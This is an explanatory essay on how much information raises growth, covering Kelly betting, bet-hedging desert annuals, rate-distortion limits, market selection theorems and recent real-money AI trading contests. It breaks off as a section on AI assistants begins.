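A cue that is right 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits of information. After each cue, the lineage should give 90% of its seeds the form the cue points to and 10% the other. In nine years out of ten, 90% of the seeds survive instead of 50%, which is 1.8 times as many. In the tenth year, only 10% survive, a fifth as many as without the cue. After ten years, the lineage has 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40, times as many plants as it would have had without the cue, a factor of 1.44 per year. If it gave all its seeds the form the cue points to, the first wrong cue would destroy it.

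Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues consider ten equally likely environments, in each of which only organisms with the matching form survive. Without a cue, a tenth of the population survives. A 1-bit cue halves the number of possible environments to five, which doubles the surviving share to a fifth.

### When a mismatch is not fatal

Most mistakes in nature are less drastic. In another example from the same paper, the wrong form still leaves one offspring.

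| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-year form | 5 | 1 |
| Dry-year form | 1 | 3 |

When wet and dry years are equally likely, the lineage now does best with 62.5% wet-year seeds. It multiplies by 3.5 in wet years and 1.75 in dry ones, for a growth rate of 1.31 bits. With a perfect cue, it multiplies by 5 and 3, and the rate rises to 1.95 bits. The cue therefore adds about 0.65 bits to the growth rate, equivalent to an extra factor of 1.56 per year, although it still carries 1 bit of information.

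Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain the gap by comparing the real forms with imaginary "extremist" ones that each survive in only one kind of year. For this plant, the wet extremist has fitness 7 in wet years and the dry extremist has fitness 3.5 in dry years, as in the fatal case. A real wet-year plant does as well as a mixture of 5/7 wet extremists and 2/7 dry extremists, because 5/7 × 7 = 5 and 2/7 × 3.5 = 1. A real dry-year plant matches a mixture of 1/7 wet and 6/7 dry extremists.

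Every real plant is therefore already partly hedged. By mixing the two forms, the lineage can place any effective bet on a wet year between 1/7 and 5/7. Without a cue, it needs a bet of 1/2, which is in that range, so it grows as fast as the extreme forms would. A perfect cue calls for a bet of 1 or 0, which the real forms can't provide. The resulting divergence is log(7/5) = 0.49 bits in wet years and log(7/6) = 0.22 bits in dry ones, or 0.35 on average. Subtracting this from 1 bit leaves a gain of 0.65 bits from the cue, which is smaller because real plants can survive in the wrong kind of year.

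The shortfall depends on the cue. The table shows the value of three cues at even odds, in bits of growth per year.

| How often the cue is right | Mutual information | Value if a mismatch is fatal | Value if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The 70% cue keeps its full value because the plant can make the bets it calls for, 0.7 and 0.3. Raising accuracy from 90% to 100% adds 0.47 bits of information but only about 0.2 bits of growth.

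When mistakes are mild, most of a cue's information can fail to increase growth. An earlier paper with the same title, Bergstrom and Lachmann's *The fitness value of information* (2005), describes three environments, in each of which the right form has twice the fitness of the other two. If the environments are equally likely, a perfect cue carries 1.58 bits but adds only 0.58 bits of growth.

Real organisms may also be slow to change form. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (Chatterjee, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) models populations that switch gradually between two forms while the environment changes, and measures how much information the mix of forms contains about the environment. If the overall frequencies of the forms and environments stay constant, more information always means faster growth, but each further gain raises growth by less.

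### Why mutual information is an upper bound

In all these examples, the value of a cue is at most its mutual information. A short argument in Bergstrom and Lachmann's 2004 paper explains why there must be a limit. Suppose one lineage follows a perfect cue to one of two equally likely states. A second lineage has no cue, but half its seeds always do what the first lineage does after a wet cue, and the other half do what it does after a dry cue. Every year, half of the second lineage's seeds do the same thing as the first lineage, and the other half can't have negative fitness. The second lineage therefore multiplies at least half as fast as the first, so the cue can't be worth more than 1 bit.

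For imperfect cues, this argument gives only a loose limit, the entropy of the cue itself. A 90% cue that says "wet" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit but provides only 0.53 bits about the weather. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues tighten the limit by comparing how far a lineage's effective bets fall short of the true odds with and without the cue:

value of the cue = I(E; C) − (divergence with the cue − divergence without it)

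The value can exceed the mutual information only if the bracket is negative. We can rule this out by averaging the effective bets of the best strategy with the cue over all cues. Averaging can't increase the divergence, and often reduces it because errors cancel. With the perfect cue in the non-fatal example, the plant effectively bets 5/7 on a wet year when it should bet 1, and 1/7 when it should bet 0. Its average bet is 3/7, close to the true odds of 1/2, and the divergence falls from 0.35 bits to 0.015.

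A lineage without the cue could make those average bets every year, so its best strategy must be at least as good. Its divergence is therefore no larger than that of the lineage with the cue, and the bracket can't be negative.

This proof assumes that every individual receives the same cue, and the limit can fail when individuals perceive different signals.

### Value in one generation

Economists and behavioural biologists usually measure information differently, by its decision-theoretic value, which is the rise in expected payoff that a cue brings to a single decision. In the non-fatal example at even odds, the best choice without a cue is to produce only wet-year seeds, with an expected 3 offspring each. A perfect cue raises the expected number to 4, so it is worth one offspring.

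The decision-theoretic value depends on the scale of the payoffs. If every fitness in the table were ten times as high, it would be ten offspring, while the fitness value would still be 0.65 bits. The best strategy can also differ between the two measures. In the fatal case, the strategy with the highest expected payoff in one generation dies out in the first dry year.

The right measure depends on whether gains compound. Kelly imagines a gambler who can bet one dollar each week but can't reinvest the winnings. That gambler should bet the whole dollar on the result with the highest expected payoff, because a loss this week doesn't reduce next week's stake. The logarithm in Kelly's result comes from reinvestment and requires no assumption about how much the gambler enjoys money or fears losing it.

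Both approaches give the same best strategy when one state is common enough. If at least five years in seven are wet, the non-fatal plant should produce only wet-year seeds on either measure. When nine years in ten are wet, a perfect cue adds only 0.16 bits of growth, although its mutual information with the environment is 0.47 bits.

*The Physics of Life* (2025) classifies the fitness value of information as a kind of semantic information, which counts information only to the extent that it affects the organism. Mutual information limits how much the population's growth rate can increase, and the payoffs determine how much of that possible increase occurs.

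### Evidence from the Sonoran Desert

Real desert plants both hedge and respond to cues. In *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016) studied 12 species near Tucson, using 32 years of records on seedlings and 25 years on dormant seeds. The average share of seeds that sprouted in a year ranged from 9% to 69% across species. They used a model of each species' growth and survival to predict how much it should hedge. Species that should hedge more generally did have lower germination, with a correlation of 0.65 between prediction and observation. The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* similarly reports that species whose success varies more from year to year keep more of their seeds dormant.

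In all 12 species, more seeds also tended to germinate in years when seedlings went on to reproduce well, although the relationship was often loose. Gremer and colleagues then ran simulations in which a few plants with the observed year-to-year variation in germination entered a population that germinated the same fraction of its seeds every year. The variable plants spread in nine species. In the other three, they did worse than the plants with constant germination, so responding to conditions doesn't always help.

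The researchers also simulated plants with perfect hindsight, whose seeds all sprouted in good years and all stayed dormant in bad ones. In every species, these plants spread when rare, multiplying by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 each year. Some of this advantage may not come from information, because the model includes competition and a rare type can benefit from being different. But the result suggests that the real plants' cues leave a lot of uncertainty, which would explain why those plants still hedge.

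### Paying for a sensor

Selection favors the ability to use a cue as long as having that ability reduces growth by less than the cue's fitness value adds. In the fatal case at even odds, a lineage could give up almost half its offspring in exchange for a perfect sensor and still outgrow one without it. For a sensor that is right 90% of the time, the limit is about 31%.

*The value of information gathering in phage–bacteria warfare* uses a simulation of viruses that infect bacteria to measure how much reproduction a virus can give up for information and still outcompete an uninformed rival. Each virus can lie dormant inside its host or multiply and burst out. One strain follows the best fixed strategy and releases 15 new viruses per burst, while the other adjusts its strategy to information about its surroundings. The informed strain wins when both have equal bursts, but it starts to lose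 if collecting the information reduces its burst to somewhere between 12 and 13.

Sensors for rare events often reduce growth more than their warnings raise it. If an antibiotic appears in one generation out of a hundred, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and even a perfect warning that all cells share can't raise growth by more than about 6% per generation. Lacoste and colleagues say this trade-off may explain why some bacteria switch into a dormant state at random instead of detecting antibiotics.

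Selection can settle such trade-offs because the same lineage bears the drawbacks and gets the benefits. The seeds that respond to autumn rain are also the ones that grow and leave offspring, so a better response becomes more common. In Kelly's example, the gambler both receives the reports and owns the capital that grows. The wire provides the information, but the gambler's winnings give nobody a reason to build a second wire unless the gambler pays for it.

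## When more information does not raise growth

A lineage of desert plants grows faster if its seeds can sense autumn rain, but it would gain nothing from sensing when the sun rises on Mars, though both would provide information in the technical sense. So even an organism that uses information only for its own growth can gather many bits without growing any faster. In some situations, extra information makes it grow more slowly.

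### Bits an organism can't use

The number of bits a cue carries depends on what counts as the environment. If the environment is only "wet year" or "dry year", the time of sunrise on Mars has no mutual information with it. If the description also covers the planets, the same cue carries many bits. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (Rivoire and Leibler, 2010) uses the example of a horse race in which only first place pays. Five equally good horses can finish in 120 different orders, so a full report of the result carries 6.9 bits, but a gambler can use only the 2.3 bits that identify the winner.

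Lachmann (2013) argues in *The value of information in signals and cues* that a cue's information translates fully into growth only if the lineage bet-hedges over whatever the cue is about, both before and after receiving it. Beetles might hedge over the location of ants, but lions don't, so a cue about an ant's location adds less to a lion lineage's growth than the cue's full information content.

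Relevant information can still be too weak to change what an organism does. The desert plant whose wrong form still leaves one offspring should produce only wet-year seeds whenever the chance of a wet year is at least 71%. If nine years in ten are wet and a cue is right 75% of the time in both wet and dry years, the chance of a wet year after a "dry" cue is still 75%, so the plant should still produce only wet-year seeds. The cue therefore adds nothing to growth, even though it carries 0.07 bits of information about the weather.

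The same thing happens in a model of bacteria that can switch on antibiotic resistance genes (Moffett and Eckford, 2021, *Minimal informational requirements for fitness*). In one example, switching on the genes lowers a cell's fitness from 2 to 1.75 when there is no antibiotic, and raises it from 0.75 to 1 when there is. If the antibiotic is absent 80% or 90% of the time, a poor sensor doesn't improve growth. If one form of the cell did best in every environment, even a perfect sensor wouldn't improve growth.

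Some cues only repeat information an organism already has. Suppose each year has a 90% chance of being like the last, so that last year's weather carries 0.53 bits about this year's. If only plants with the right form survive, every living plant's form already records last year's weather. Seeds that can inherit a tendency towards their parent's form would gain nothing from a sensor that detected last year's weather. Rivoire and Leibler show that in such cases a cue is worth only what it adds to the inherited information.

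The timing of information also matters. Nemenman (2011) points out in *Information theory and adaptation* that, because every action takes time, bits are useful only if they help predict conditions at the moment of action. For example, a seed that has already sprouted can't use even a perfect record of the season's rain to decide when to sprout.

### When each individual senses for itself

Rivoire and Leibler drop the basic model's assumption that all individuals share a cue, and let each one perceive the environment through its own imperfect sensor. They show that growth can then rise by more than a cue's mutual information. They keep the model's other two assumptions, that individuals inherit no information about past environments and that only those matching the current environment survive.

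When wet and dry years are equally likely and the wrong form is fatal, a shared cue that is right 90% of the time raises growth by its full 0.53 bits. Suppose instead that each seed senses the rain separately, also with 90% accuracy and with errors independent of the other seeds' errors. Each seed's reading still carries 0.53 bits. If every seed follows its own reading, 90% of the seeds have the right form every year, compared with 50% in a lineage without a cue. The lineage's yearly growth factor is therefore 1.8 times as large, a gain of log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits. After ten years, it has about 357 times as many plants as it would without a cue, while a shared cue would give it only about 40 times as many.

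The two lineages make equally many errors, but at different times. A shared cue misleads every seed in one year out of ten, so the lineage has to hedge against it. Separate errors kill a tenth of the seeds every year but never threaten the whole lineage. They also spread the seeds over both forms, so the lineage hedges without any seed having to ignore its sensor. With two environments, trusting the sensor is the best strategy as long as its error rate is below the probability of the rarer environment. Above that rate, individuals that perceive the rarer environment should respond to it only some of the time.

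This is consistent with information theory. In a large population, the readings taken together reveal the weather almost perfectly, because nine seeds in ten agree. The gain in growth still can't exceed the information in the shared signal before each seed's sensor distorts it. In this example, that limit is 1 bit. The effect does not occur in Kelly's gambling model, where a single gambler decides how to bet all the money.

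### How little information is enough

Rate-distortion theory gives the minimum information a population needs to reach a given growth rate. Engineers developed it to find out how far they could compress a message while keeping errors below a set limit. In biology, the "error" is the growth a population loses because its information is imperfect.

Moffett and Eckford solve this problem for organisms with separate sensors, two equally likely environments and a fatal mismatch. If the sensor is right with probability q in both environments, then:

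gain in growth = 1 + log q

information = 1 + q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)

The table applies these formulas to four growth targets.

| Gain in growth (bits per year) | Accuracy needed | Information needed (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 59% | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 71% | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 84% | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

Half of the possible gain requires about an eighth of the information. The last quarter requires more information than the first three quarters together.

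Real bacteria seem to face a similar curve. *Information and fitness* (Taylor, Tishby and Bialek, 2007) uses measurements of how fast *E. coli* grows with different amounts of lactose and of the proteins that process it. A cell that adjusted its protein levels perfectly could grow up to 1.6% faster. It could gain about 1% with protein levels that hardly depend on the amount of lactose, but the last 0.1% would take well over one bit of information. The machinery that regulates a gene can typically carry less than two bits, so Taylor and colleagues suggest that cells need nearly all of that capacity to grow reasonably well.

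They conclude that selection for fitness continually raises the minimum number of bits organisms must have about their environment. This is right for the minimum, but an organism can exceed it by tracking things that don't affect its growth, and selection does not favour those extra bits. The minimum can also change from moment to moment. *Subjective Distortion* (Abin, Gohari and Eckford, 2026) analyses problems in which the accuracy required depends on past actions. For example, a cell that has just stored plenty of one nutrient may lose little by failing to detect more of it.

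When gathering information slows growth, the best sensor is often only moderately accurate. Suppose that in Moffett and Eckford's model each bit a sensor gathers lowers growth by one bit. A perfect sensor then raises growth by 1 bit and lowers it by 1 bit, so it is no better than having no sensor. A sensor that is right 95% of the time adds a net 0.21 bits of growth, and the best sensor, which is right about 78% of the time, adds a net 0.40. A lineage with the 78% sensor would outgrow one with the 95% sensor, so selection would reduce the amount of information in the population.

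### When others respond

Extra information can lower an individual's fitness when competitors change their behaviour in response. A plant that learns to predict the weather doesn't have this problem, because it can ignore useless cues and its predictions don't change the weather. Lachmann shows how information can do harm with a game in which two females choose in turn between a high-quality and a low-quality male, and the second female sees the first one's choice.

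A female who has the high-quality male to herself gets a fitness of 5, and one who has the low-quality male to herself gets 1. If both choose the high-quality male, they get 2 each, and if both choose the low-quality one, they get 0.

When neither female can tell the males apart, the second does best by choosing the male the first didn't choose. Each female then has an even chance of getting 5 or 1, for an average of 3. Copying the first female's choice would give the second only 2 or 0.

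Now suppose the first female can recognise quality, and the second responds to this. The first chooses the better male. The second gets 2 by copying her and only 1 by taking the other male, so she copies. Both end up with 2, and the first female has lost a third of her fitness by becoming better informed.

She can't recover it by ignoring what she knows, as her average fitness in each case shows:

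| First female's choice | Second female avoids her mate | Second female copies her |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 1 |
| The better male | 5 | 2 |

Using the information is better for first females in both columns. If first females who recognise quality start out rare and second females still avoid their mates, the informed ones get 5 instead of 3 and become more common. Copying then becomes the better response for second females, and everyone's fitness falls to 2. A first female who chose at random would then do even worse. Selection therefore favours the informed type at every stage, although the population ends up with lower fitness than when nobody was informed.

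The loss depends on the second female's response. If the first could keep her knowledge secret, she would still get 5. So whether information raises growth in a competitive setting can depend on who else knows about it.

### Is information itself selected?

*Is information a selectable trait?* (Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami, 2014) treats information as the trait z in the Price equation. The study used Avida, a program in which small pieces of code, called organisms, copy themselves, mutate and compete. Each of the 400 organisms had a genome of 100 instructions, drawn from 26 kinds. The ancestor used 15 of its instructions to copy itself, and the other 85 did nothing. Organisms that evolved to perform any of nine logical operations received more processing time and so reproduced faster.

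To measure a genome's information, the researchers replaced each instruction with every alternative and checked whether the organism's fitness fell. An instruction counted as zero if any alternative could replace it without lowering fitness, and as one full unit, about 4.7 bits, if none could. The ancestor's genome had roughly 15 units. Repeating these checks for every organism over 14,000 generations took more than 10 billion fitness tests.

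Information increased as working code replaced the empty instructions. The covariance between information and fitness was positive on average, while the transmission term was negative because most mutations destroyed information. Mirmomeni and colleagues take the gap between the two terms as a sign of how strongly selection acts on a trait. The gap was wide for information, small for genome length in a separate experiment, and absent for a neutral marker. The marker was the difference in frequency between two instructions that had no effect on fitness.

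Mirmomeni and colleagues conclude that information is strongly selected and causes high fitness. But their measure counts an instruction as information only if changing it would lower fitness, so it excludes stored information that is irrelevant to fitness, however accurate. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that selection accumulates information that already matters for reproduction. The researchers also limit the result to a fixed environment. After a sudden change, they expect the old information to have a negative covariance with fitness, because instructions that fitted the previous environment may no longer help.

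### Information that matters to a system's own existence

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, give a more general way to count only the bits that matter. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. To test for it, they scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and see whether the system then persists less well.

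Moving rocks between fields hardly affects how many of them crumble within a year, so a rock's correlations with its field do almost nothing to help it last. The same is true of a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean for an hour. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter is more likely to starve if it is moved to a random forest, because its memories of the hiding places no longer match its surroundings.

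One can find the smallest amount of information that preserves a system's chances of persisting by scrambling more or less of the correlation between the system and its environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this information the meaningful bits and the rest meaningless bits. Information can even have negative value, as it would for a mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it.

*Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applies the test to simulated foragers. *The Physics of Life* reports that adding noise to a forager's food sensor at first makes no difference to its expected lifetime, but beyond a threshold, more noise steadily shortens it. The foragers could therefore lose some information about food without harm.

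Semantic information differs from useful information because it counts only what helps a system continue to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert contrast it with approaches that assign a system a goal from outside, such as valuing news about tomorrow's share prices by how much it helps a trader. A train timetable is useful to a passenger going to a concert, even if missing the concert wouldn't shorten the passenger's life.

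For an AI assistant, the answer also depends on whose existence we consider. Suppose someone scrambled the link between an assistant's answers and the tax code. Its client might overpay their taxes by thousands, so the lost information was useful to the client. But if the client never noticed and kept renewing the subscription, the assistant would last as long as before, so its knowledge of tax law would contain no semantic information for the assistant.

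## When markets favour accurate beliefs

A trader with better information keeps the profit and can bet more next time. An assistant that knows tax law may gain nothing from that knowledge, because its clients keep the savings. If the trader's advantage compounds, people with false beliefs should lose their money, and most of the money in a market should end up with people whose beliefs are accurate. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether markets work this way.

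### From firms to investors

The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that a firm can survive without understanding why it makes a profit. Profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whether the result came from reasoning or luck. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that firms which happen to act as if they maximised returns will prosper and expand, so economists can treat firms as profit-maximisers even if no manager makes the calculations. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes how others extended the argument to investors. In Paul Cootner's 1964 version of this idea, known as the market selection hypothesis, people who forecast better than average accumulate wealth, their forecasts get more weight in the market, and prices move closer to true values.

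Alchian saw that a firm only has to beat its actual rivals, so a poor performer can survive if the others are worse. In a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends pay out so much that a run of losses eventually bankrupts them. Firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting indefinitely.

### Two traders and one uncertain event

The main theorems assume complete markets, in which traders can bet on every possible event. The simplest such bet is an Arrow security, which pays one unit of money if a particular event occurs and nothing otherwise.

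Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, work through a small market of this kind. In each period an event either happens or doesn't, and traders can buy a security for each outcome. Every trader consumes part of their wealth and bets the rest in proportion to their beliefs, as Kelly's gambler does, but here the traders' own bets set the odds.

Suppose the event has a probability of 0.7. One trader believes 0.7, the other believes 0.5, and each bets $100. The accurate trader puts $70 on the event and $30 against it, while the other puts $50 on each side. Since $120 of the $200 is bet on the event, the event security's price is 0.6, the average of the two beliefs weighted by wealth. If the event happens, the accurate trader collects 70/120 of the pool, or $116.67, and the other gets $83.33. If it doesn't happen, the accurate trader gets $75 and the other gets $125.

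So the accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 1.4 when the event happens and by 0.6 when it doesn't. The long-run growth rate of this ratio is:

0.7 log 1.4 + 0.3 log 0.6 = 0.119 bits per period

This equals the divergence of the belief 0.5 from the truth. Over 100 periods in which the event occurs 70 times, the accurate trader's relative wealth grows about 3,750-fold, and the price of the event security rises from 0.6 to almost 0.7. Blume and Easley point out that shares of wealth follow Bayes' rule, as the shares of plant types in a population do.

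Through bad luck, the accurate trader is behind in 35% of cases after ten periods, but in about 2% after 100 periods.

### Patience can make up for false beliefs

The two traders in the example save equally. Blume and Easley define a survival index that also covers traders who don't:

s = log β − D(p‖x)

Here p stands for the true probabilities and x for the trader's beliefs, so the second term measures how far the beliefs diverge from the truth. The discount factor β measures patience, meaning how much the trader values consumption next period compared with consumption now. In the example, β equals the fraction of their wealth that the trader keeps and bets. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses their whole share of wealth.

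If the inaccurate trader keeps 95% of their wealth each period and the accurate one keeps 87.5%, which is 7.9% less, their indices are equal. Neither trader disappears. Each will at some time hold nearly all the wealth and later lose it, so the price keeps swinging between 0.5 and 0.7.

If the accurate trader keeps only 85%, the inaccurate one will typically be 18 times as rich after 100 periods. The price of the event security then approaches 0.5, even though the accurate trader knows the true probability. Saving more helps a trader persist, and here it outweighs better information, much as stored templates outweighed accuracy in the market for accounting assistants.

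### What the theorems say

Blume and Easley's first theorem, from 1992, is about traders who follow fixed rules for saving and betting. If one trader's rule gives the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader ends up with all the wealth. Among traders who save at the same rate, the winning rule is to bet in proportion to the true probabilities.

This makes the Kelly betting result a selection theorem, meaning that it describes which kinds of agent survive a selection process. It holds only if agents can keep reinvesting their winnings, and it doesn't show that anyone should want the highest growth rate.

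As with desert plants, selection acts only on traders' bets, whatever they believe. A trader who knows the true probability but stakes 90% in the hope of a higher return loses 0.22 bits of growth per period compared with the best rule. A trader who believes the probability is 0.6 and stakes 60% loses only 0.03 bits, and so will come out ahead of the first.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, studied traders who choose how much to save. Among traders with the same discount factor, those who predict accurately end up the most prosperous. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every economy in which total resources stay within fixed limits and nobody can gain without someone else losing. Complete competitive markets meet the second condition. In such economies, survival depends only on patience and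 beliefs, not on attitudes to risk.

Their explanation is that traders with different beliefs expect different futures. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.5 considers a long history in which it happens 70% of the time practically impossible, so they gladly sell their claims on wealth in that future to pay for more in the futures they expect. The accurate trader buys these claims and collects on them when that future arrives.

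### Selection picks the closest belief

If no trader is right, the market favours the one whose belief diverges least from the truth. Suppose the event still has a probability of 0.7, but one trader believes 0.5 and the other 0.9. If they start with equal wealth, their errors cancel and the price is 0.7. But the first trader's belief has the smaller divergence, 0.12 bits against 0.22, so that trader gradually takes all the wealth and the price falls to 0.5. Selecting the more accurate trader has made the price less accurate. Massari's *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this general objection to the standard models, and argues that prices can stay accurate if some traders partly adopt the market's consensus as their own belief.

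Most traders also learn as they go. Blume and Easley show that complete markets favour Bayesian learners who start with the truth among their hypotheses and, within that group, those with fewer unknown quantities to estimate. All of these learners eventually reach the truth, but a trader with one fewer quantity to estimate gets there faster. That trader's wealth relative to the slower learner's grows roughly with the square root of time, so the slower learner's share of wealth shrinks towards zero.

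*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies markets in which Bayesian learners compete with no-regret learners, algorithms that make no assumptions about what causes events. An algorithm's regret is how far its accumulated growth falls short of the growth it would have had from the best fixed bet in hindsight. Easley and colleagues prove that a trader survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a constant. Computer scientists usually consider an algorithm successful if its regret grows with the logarithm of time, but that isn't enough to survive against a Bayesian who starts with a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth.

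A Bayesian whose list of possible probabilities omits the true one does much worse. If the truth is 0.7 and the list contains only 0.6 and 0.8, the trader settles on 0.6 and loses 0.03 bits every period after that. Any no-regret learner will eventually drive this trader out. Tiny random mistakes in updating have the same effect. Which learner wins therefore depends on whether the Bayesian's assumptions fit the market. Easley and colleagues propose hybrid algorithms that switch methods when the Bayesian forecasts fall behind.

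These results compare traders who already have different beliefs or ways of learning. It is harder to tell whether markets reward people for gathering information, because other traders can learn from prices. If prices reveal everything that informed traders know, the information gives them no advantage. Mailath and Sandroni (2000) found in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* that better information can help a trader survive, but that the amount of noise in the market also matters. In Emanuela Sciubba's 2005 model, where informed traders pay for their information, uninformed traders survive.

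### How false beliefs survive

Accurate traders can't profit from other people's mistakes if the market offers no way to bet against them. Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset that always doubles in value. One trader knows this, and an optimist expects it to triple. Both earn the same return, but the optimist saves more because they expect a higher one. If the two start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. A security that paid out only when the asset failed to triple would let the accurate trader win the optimist's money.

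Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but the problem is general. Coury shows that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never converge on the truth, no matter how patient the traders are.

False beliefs may also survive because the people who hold them take more risk, though this is more disputed. De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed in 1990 that noise traders, who trade on signals that contain no real information, can earn higher expected returns than informed traders because they take more risk. In 1991 they argued that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market.

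Blume and Easley test the argument with a simpler model in which each trader bets on a separate coin at even money. Suppose every coin lands heads 70% of the time. Accurate traders put 70% of their money on heads, and noise traders, who believe the chance is 90%, put 90% on heads.

| | Change in expected wealth per round | Typical change per round over a long run |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate trader | +16% | +8.6% |
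| Noise trader | +32% | −6.9% |

In their 1991 model, De Long and colleagues accepted that most noise traders would do badly, but thought that a lucky few would grow rich fast enough to raise the whole group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley reply that the group's share can rise this way only if there are infinitely many traders. In any finite group, even the lucky traders eventually do badly, and a larger group only takes longer to lose its share. They also object that trading doesn't affect prices in the 1991 model. If noise traders came to dominate a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and informed traders could profit from those mistakes.

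Noise traders may still affect prices while they last, and perhaps afterwards. Kogan, Ross and colleagues argued in 2006 that traders with false beliefs can move prices even when their share of wealth has become negligible, so survival and influence on prices are separate questions. Blume and Easley answer that this and similar papers describe economies whose total resources grow without limit. In those economies, survival depends on how quickly a trader's enjoyment of extra consumption declines, as well as on accurate beliefs and patience.

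### AI agents with their own accounts

An AI agent that trades from its own account is the closest AI counterpart to a plant that senses autumn rain. It uses the information itself, and a gain leaves it with more to invest.

An agent's information is valuable only if market prices don't already reflect it. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, expresses an agent's growth rate as the divergence of market prices from the truth, minus the divergence of the agent's beliefs from the truth. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the market price is 0.68. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 gains only 0.09% per bet, which a small fee would wipe out. An agent that believes it is 0.75 loses about 0.55% per bet, although its forecast is only five percentage points off.

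Qian also tested language models on questions with known answers, including mathematics and coding tasks. Each extra bit of information a model had about the answer raised its calculated growth by about 0.95 bits, close to the theoretical limit of 1. Overconfidence made the weakest model's growth negative. But the models didn't have to compete with a market whose prices already reflected most of the answers, and trials with real markets have gone less well.

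In autumn 2025, the start-up Nof1 ran one of the first such trials, Alpha Arena, in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency futures with real money and no human intervention. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six models trade on Kalshi, an exchange whose contracts pay a dollar if an event occurs and are therefore real Arrow securities. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes a third trial, in which ten models traded mainly currencies at live prices.

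| Trial | Starting capital per model | Duration | Worst and best return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | $10,000 | Just over two weeks | −63% and +22% |
| Prediction Arena (Kalshi) | $10,000 | 57 days | −31% and −16% |
| HKU Business School | $100,000 | Six weeks | −15% and +10% |

Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports the final results of Alpha Arena. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek gained $489, while the other four models lost between $3,081 and $6,267. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek had both roughly doubled their money a week before the end, so the size of their gains depended heavily on the closing date. DeepSeek came second here, but a later version came last in the HKU trial. Qwen models finished first in both, which is suggestive but could easily be a coincidence.

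In Prediction Arena, the model that won the largest share of its bets didn't finish first. An early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 won 52% of the bets it held until the outcome was known, but lost 20% of its money. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, won 31% and lost 16%. The share of bets won is a poor measure of accuracy, so these results don't prove that markets fail to reward it. A trader who buys contracts at 20 cents, each paying $1 if it wins, makes a good profit by winning 30% of the time.

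Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between the models to skill rather than luck, but their data can't establish this. Each model had one account, and between 71% and 97% of its settled bets were about the weather, so a single surprise could affect many of them. On 11 February, Grok's account lost 9% in a few hours when several related bets lost. The six models also settled only 700 bets in total, while an agent with the small advantage described above (a belief of 0.7 against a price of 0.68) would need about 2,100 independent bets before its expected growth outweighed ordinary luck.

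The trials do support the weaker conclusion that these models, as a group, didn't have a large enough information advantage over the market to cover their costs. All six lost money on Kalshi in both halves of the trial. They lost much less on another exchange, Polymarket, where they could choose among far more markets, but their average return over four weeks was still −1.1%. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* warns that early successes may be luck and that the run was short. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the losses are weak evidence of what the best agents could do now.

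Simulations can supply more bets, but they have their own problems. In *KellyBench*, models bet on a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, with instructions to maximise the long-run growth of their betting money. According to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026), the best of the eight leading systems tested lost 8% on average, and many runs ended in ruin. Replays of financial markets can instead make a model look too good, because it may remember what happened. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes research in which the performance of the best trading agents fell by half or more when they were tested on periods after their training data ended.

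Even a long and well-designed contest might not select for accurate agents, because the owner decides what happens to the money. Suppose one AI agent always bets as if an event's probability were 0.5 and another as if it were 0.9, when it is really 0.7. If the owner lets each keep its winnings, the first will end up with nearly all the money. If the owner divides the money equally again after every bet, the two together always put 70% on the event, which maximizes the owner's long-run growth. Qian also recommends spreading capital over agents that make different errors and rebalancing regularly. Rebalancing raises the owner's growth by moving money from winners to losers, so the more accurate agent never takes over.

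Trading results also have little effect on which models spread. OpenAI's GPT-5 lost 63% of its account's value in Alpha Arena, but OpenAI's income came from subscribers and business customers. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that many organizers of AI trading contests use them to launch other products, and that Nof1's own business is a system that lets people build trading agents for their own strategies. Such a company can grow while the agents in its contest lose money. Trading would select among models only if someone used the profits to run more copies of the winners or to build their successors.

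## When the user gains the information and the AI system does the growing

A trading agent that reinvests its profits can use its information to grow. But when an assistant finds a deduction that saves a client $5,000 in tax, its developer usually gets the same monthly fee as if the assistant had missed it.

### How much of the gain comes back

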